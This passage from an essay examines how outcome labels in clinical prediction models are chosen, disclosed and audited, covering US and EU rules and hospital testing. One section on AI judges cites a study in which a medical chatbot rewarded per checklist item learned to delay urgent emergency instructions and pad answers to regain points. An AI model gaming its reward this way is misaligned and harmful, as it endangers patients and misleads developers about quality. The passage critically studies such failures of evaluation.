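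The third outcome can be useful even if it is imperfect, as long as its errors have different causes from the errors in the labels. In the cost study, diagnoses depended on who saw a doctor, and laboratory results depended on who had a test. Both measures showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, and the flaws in either one could not easily explain that result. If the outcomes disagree, as they do in the invented audit, the hospital has to decide whether the program exists to meet needs or to prevent admissions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as disagreements about values, because mathematical language makes the debate harder for those affected to follow.

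Another objection is that a team can try many labels and report only the most flattering result, which may be due to chance. If a model has no real advantage and the team tests it on ten unrelated labels at the usual significance level of 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one label will show a significant difference. The real figure would be lower because labels for the same illness overlap. A significance level of 0.005 would reduce it to 5% or less.

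But stricter statistics would not stop a company from choosing among results that are all real. Epic's sepsis model, for example, reached a higher AUROC under SEP-1 than under the other two definitions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues wrote a program that finds the combination of labels that selects the most, or the fewest, patients from a particular group. They used it to increase the share of Black patients selected, but someone could use a similar search for less worthy aims.

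The usual protection is for the hospital to write down, before seeing any results, every label it will test and which one matters most. It also records the groups, the threshold, the outcomes it will keep out of training, and how large a difference would change its decision. It then reports all the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a lack of such planning among the threats to a trial's conclusions, and the same reasoning applies to an audit.

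People often discover what is wrong with a label by looking at the patients it selects, so a strict rule against changing a label set in advance would force a hospital to keep one it knows to be wrong. A better rule would allow changes but require the hospital to date them, explain them and report the results under both the old and new labels. The hospital should then test the new label on patients whose data did not influence the decision to adopt it.

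### When evaluation changes the system

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) raised a related problem with AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Clinicians cannot read everything that clinical AI writes, since a single vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use judges to compare versions of a system, and sometimes to train it. The paper argues that once a judge's scores determine which version patients encounter, the judge has become part of the intervention it was supposed to measure.

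The main example is software that writes up a consultation but leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note can still pass. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best may then make such omissions more common. Adding the missing criterion might not be enough. In one cited study, eight judge designs could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

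High agreement with clinicians can hide a judge's failure to detect unsafe notes. Suppose clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. A judge that passes all five and rejects five safe ones agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes but has a sensitivity of 0% for unsafe notes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe a study in which developers rewarded a medical chatbot for each item it covered on a checklist. The chatbot learned to delay urgent instructions, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that the developers had kept out of training.

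They recommend finalizing the judge's model, instructions and criteria before testing it. Developers should then compare the new version of the system with the old one on cases not used in development. The graders should be clinicians who don't know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it. Riskier changes need a test with real patients. The report on the judge should also state which criteria the developers considered and dropped, and whether a different defensible label would change the conclusions.

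The central argument is sound, and it applies to more than AI judges. If the hospital in the invented audit chooses the conditions list because of the nurse's phone calls, it can no longer use those calls as an independent test of the list. Machine-learning researchers have long kept a final test set separate for the same reason. Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn that a team is using the judge to select even if it only compares a few versions informally and keeps the best.

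Review by independent clinicians protects against a system that has learned to score well with its judge, but the clinicians can miss what the judge missed if they use the same criteria. If those criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, a note without the chest-pain warning could pass both reviews. Before either review, the developer would still need to write down what the note is for and ask doctors and patients what it must contain.

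The evidence is also new. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that 19 of their 66 references are preprints and that nobody has tested whether their requirements are practical. One author co-founded a company that develops accountability infrastructure for clinical AI. The chatbot study did not measure harm to patients. But current practice could be much better. In a review they cite of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts.

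## Who must disclose and review these choices

A hospital needs to know how a label is defined before it can audit it. Several standards and laws require developers or hospitals to disclose facts about clinical models. Few cover the label's definition, and none seems to require a test against a different label.

### Standards for researchers

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out STANDING Together, a voluntary standard for the data behind health AI, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. One of its 29 recommendations is that whoever documents a dataset should state who decided which labels to include, what they called them and how they produced them. The documentation should also identify labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on someone's discretion or stand in for something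 else, and describe any attempt to reduce the bias. One of the recommendation's examples is the use of health-care cost as a proxy for need.

A developer who followed this recommendation would have had to disclose the cost label and flag it as a proxy. But the standard doesn't require anyone to try another label. It recommends reporting a model's performance in groups at risk of worse health, a check the cost score could have passed because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Alderman and colleagues accept that commercial interests may conflict with openness, and they ask developers who cannot provide the documentation to say so and explain why.

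Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist by Collins, Moons and colleagues for papers about prediction models, researchers should define the outcome and the time horizon, explain how and when they assessed the outcome, and give their reasons for choosing it. They should also report how they chose the initial inputs and when they measured each one, which would help a reader notice label leakage. Developers of the 12 deterioration systems described earlier often gave no reasons for their choice of outcome.

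The checklist is easier to satisfy than it looks. A team could write that it chose cost because every patient's record contains it, and that would count as a reason. The checklist also does not affect a vendor that publishes nothing.

### American rules in late 2026

The most detailed American duty came from the certification program for electronic record software, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the program voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) added requirements for software that supports clinical decisions.

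Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's removal. The facts include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output, its out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data.

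The list did not specifically include a definition of the label, so a developer could describe the output as "risk of sepsis" and summarise the training data without mentioning that "sepsis" meant a billing code. Still, a hospital that read the entry on training data would have known what to ask next.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It first proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, along with the "model card", as ONC called this set of facts. The final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removes the model card. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's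 *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress.

ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the work of producing them discouraged investment. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal also cited a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. That objection seems right, because a description of training data can help a committee choose between two sepsis alerts even if it is of little use to a nurse on a night shift.

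ONC also argued that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule, but neither covers the same issues.

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts certain tools that advise clinicians. Broadly, an exempt tool does not analyse images or signals and lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA further relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. Many tools inside electronic records therefore never go through FDA review.

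When the FDA does review an AI product, it expects the developer to describe the reference standard, including how specialists labelled each case and settled disagreements. Draft guidance from January 2025 sets this out for AI devices in general. FDA staff can question a poor standard, which gives them more power over labels than any other American body discussed here. But they mainly judge whether a product does what its maker claims, so software that accurately reproduces radiologists' grades of knee X-rays could pass review, even though those grades explain little of the racial gap in pain.

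The non-discrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties have applied since May 2025 and extend to simple formulas as well as AI, so they cover the 2009 kidney equation.

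Rules about racial inputs fit the cost score badly because its developers had left race out, so a hospital could search all its tools for such inputs and never examine that one. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to discover the disparity first.

### The EU's AI Act

European law comes closer to requiring someone to examine the label. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Article 10 covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure and represent. The developer's technical file must also state what the system is designed to optimise. A company that used cost to represent need would have to write that assumption down and be ready to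 defend it.

The company would defend it to the certifying body and to any public authorities that ask. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations but need not contain the reasoning in the technical file. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much.

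These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so a hospital that buys a sepsis alert today can't rely on Article 10. The 2024 text sets August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

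### What hospitals check

Much of the work therefore falls to hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Among those that did, most got models from the company that supplied their record software, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey reported higher rates of both kinds of testing.

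A local test is worth doing. Three models in Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's tools fell below the accuracy range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies covered older versions and that it already advises customers to test locally. But questioning a label takes more than testing a model against the vendor's own definition, and the survey figures do not show how many hospitals did so.

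The tests described earlier need different kinds of access, so vendor secrecy blocks some of them more than others.

| Test | What the hospital needs | Can it test a purchased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare groups at equal scores | Scores, patients' groups and a separate health outcome | Usually, if it can export the scores |
| Score predictions under several definitions | Scores with times, and detailed records | Usually |
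| Compare the target with the label | The label's definition | Only if the vendor discloses it |
| Retrain on another label and compare who is selected | Training records, inputs and method | Rarely without the vendor's help |

Even the first test is less informative if the label is secret. The hospital cannot be sure that its "separate" outcome was not used to train the model. And if it finds that Black patients are sicker at the same score, it can't tell whether the cause is the label, the inputs or the choice of training patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the label as well as the scores.

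Once the federal requirement ends, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and asking for them again at every model update. The contract should also cover the definition of the label and the rule for time zero, which the federal list did not name. A large academic hospital may get these terms, but a small rural one has less bargaining power with the company that runs its entire record system.

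Shared reviews could help smaller hospitals. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) interviews leaders of the Joint Commission, a standards group that has designed a new AI certification for organisations from major health systems to small rural clinics. Hospitals would learn little about labels from such a certificate unless the reviewers asked how developers defined them.

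### Why checking single outputs is not enough

The FDA's exemption and the EU's oversight duty both depend on people checking a model's output. A clinician can catch some errors this way, such as a score that uses another patient's blood test, but a wrong label is usually not as obvious in any single case.

Suppose a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a White patient with four have the same cost-based score. Neither score looks wrong, because patients with the same score vary widely in how many conditions they have. Assume that the number of conditions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and that Black patients average one more condition at any given score. Obermeyer and colleagues found about that difference at the 97th percentile. If a doctor compares one random patient from each group with the same score, the Black patient will be sicker only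 about 64% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the doctor would need this many patients from each group, all with similar scores:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63

Doctors don't meet patients sorted this way, but an analyst can sort them using the hospital's records. Doctors also don't see the people a score has screened out, such as the lower-scoring patients in the cost study.

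Explaining individual scores does not solve the problem. Software could accurately report that a patient's score is high because of last year's hospital bills, even if the model predicts the wrong thing. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about source code, which can show how a program reached its output but not what the output means.

Written summaries are also hard to check, because a doctor who reads one instead of the whole record will have trouble noticing what it leaves out. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information and 42% included something invented. The average potential for harm was low, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

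Human review works better if the reviewer has something independent to check against. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to screen requests for treatment in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals (22 of every 38). They could presumably compare each request with Medicare's coverage rules, whereas no rulebook gives the correct risk score for a patient. Counting reversals can also reveal a pattern that reviewers couldn't see from a single case.

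### Stating the values openly

Some researchers want developers to disclose value judgments as well as technical facts. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026) propose that each clinical AI tool come with a public statement called Values In the Model. Testers would give the tool written cases in which values conflict, then report how closely its choices matched those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups.

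In one example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. An AI system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends physical therapy and waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so an accuracy test would not reveal whose interests shaped them. In another example, clinicians split 47% to 53% over whether to respect a woman's refusal of food or use a feeding tube to protect her from imminent harm. An answer key that marked either choice wrong would hide this disagreement.

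Written cases don't suit a sepsis alert, which produces only a number, but a few sentences could state the value judgments behind it. Michigan could state that its alert predicts when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and give the number of false alarms the hospital accepts to catch one case. Nurses and patients could then challenge those choices.

Cost is a reasonable objection to the larger proposal. Many groups would have to judge the cases, and researchers would have to keep replacing the cases because published ones end up in the training data of new models. A statement about a label should add little expense, since the developer had to define the label before training the model. Testing alternative labels costs more, and a rule that required it could favour large companies.

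Vendors may also claim trade secrecy. The claim is plausible for a model's exact inputs and weights, or for a labelling process that took specialists years, but it is weaker for the definition of a label. Epic has disclosed that version 2 of its sepsis model uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and a competitor could not rebuild the model from that fact. Alderman and colleagues suggest that developers who can't share their data can still publish a summary of it.

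The objection that people will complete the forms without thinking is harder to answer. A developer could enter "health need" as both the target and the label, and a busy committee might accept it. A hospital could also change a language model's instructions after the vendor had tested it, making the statement out of date. Disclosure would probably do more good if someone had to act on it. For example, a hospital could require its purchasing committee to name a second outcome and test the model against it before signing.

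### A proposal to regulate validity

The proposal by Mukundan and colleagues (August 2026, revised in October) would attach consequences to a failed test. An organisation that uses AI to make important decisions about people would have to write a document, called a Validity Case, that states exactly what it claims the output means and shows that the evidence supports the claim.

The evidence would have to establish construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach also discuss, as well as internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, after checks for problems such as leakage. External validity means that it also holds for the people and workflow where the organisation will use the system. Accuracy alone would not establish any of the three. Transparency, on this account, means access to this evidence as well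 as to the model's workings.

They explain why with a short piece of mathematics. Let o be everything in the records and z the thing nobody measured, such as a patient's need for care. Any theory q about how need relates to the records gives a joint distribution:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing over every possible z gives p(o), whichever theory is used. The records therefore fit every such theory equally well, and collecting more records of the same kind cannot show which one is right. In the invented example from the cost discussion, a bill of 6,300 fits a person with nine conditions if the health system spends 700 on each, or a person with about six if it spends 1,000. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as blood tests, or a well-supported assumption about spending.

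An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no clear meaning, the organisation must reword or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the organisation must gather more or hold back. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use can go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the organisation must stop relying on the output and reconsider past decisions.

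This would have made a difference for the cost score. A vendor that claimed the score measured health need would have failed once someone compared how ill patients with equal scores were, and hospitals would have had to reconsider the patients they had passed over. The vendor could have kept selling the score for budgeting if it had claimed only to predict spending. Screening for diabetic retinopathy would start from a stronger position, because the damage is visible in a photograph of the eye. But good results on clear images would not justify using it in a clinic whose photographs are often too poor to grade.

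The proposal also covers claims that staff make in practice, whatever the official documents say. For example, a vendor's evidence that its software estimates the length of nursing home stays would not justify an insurer in ending payment on the predicted day.

Nobody has yet tested whether a Validity Case improves decisions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge this and want researchers to check whether different assessors reach consistent findings. They set no universal standard of accuracy, which is sensible because the stakes vary, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment. They also warn that "a completed template alone provides no assurance", so the scheme needs independent reviewers with time and medical knowledge, whom small hospitals often lack. Their legal argument extends a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court, so other countries would need a basis in their own law.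 A hospital could adopt the idea sooner by making a Validity Case a condition of purchase.

A valid claim can still be the wrong one to act on. If its error for cancer patients were fixed, the UK's liver score could pass every test of validity as a measure of years gained within five years. Patients in their thirties would still object that years gained after the fifth aren't counted. The proposal requires a comparison of benefits and harms and recommends drawing on what affected communities know about the consequences, but it doesn't specify who makes the final decision when those communities disagree.
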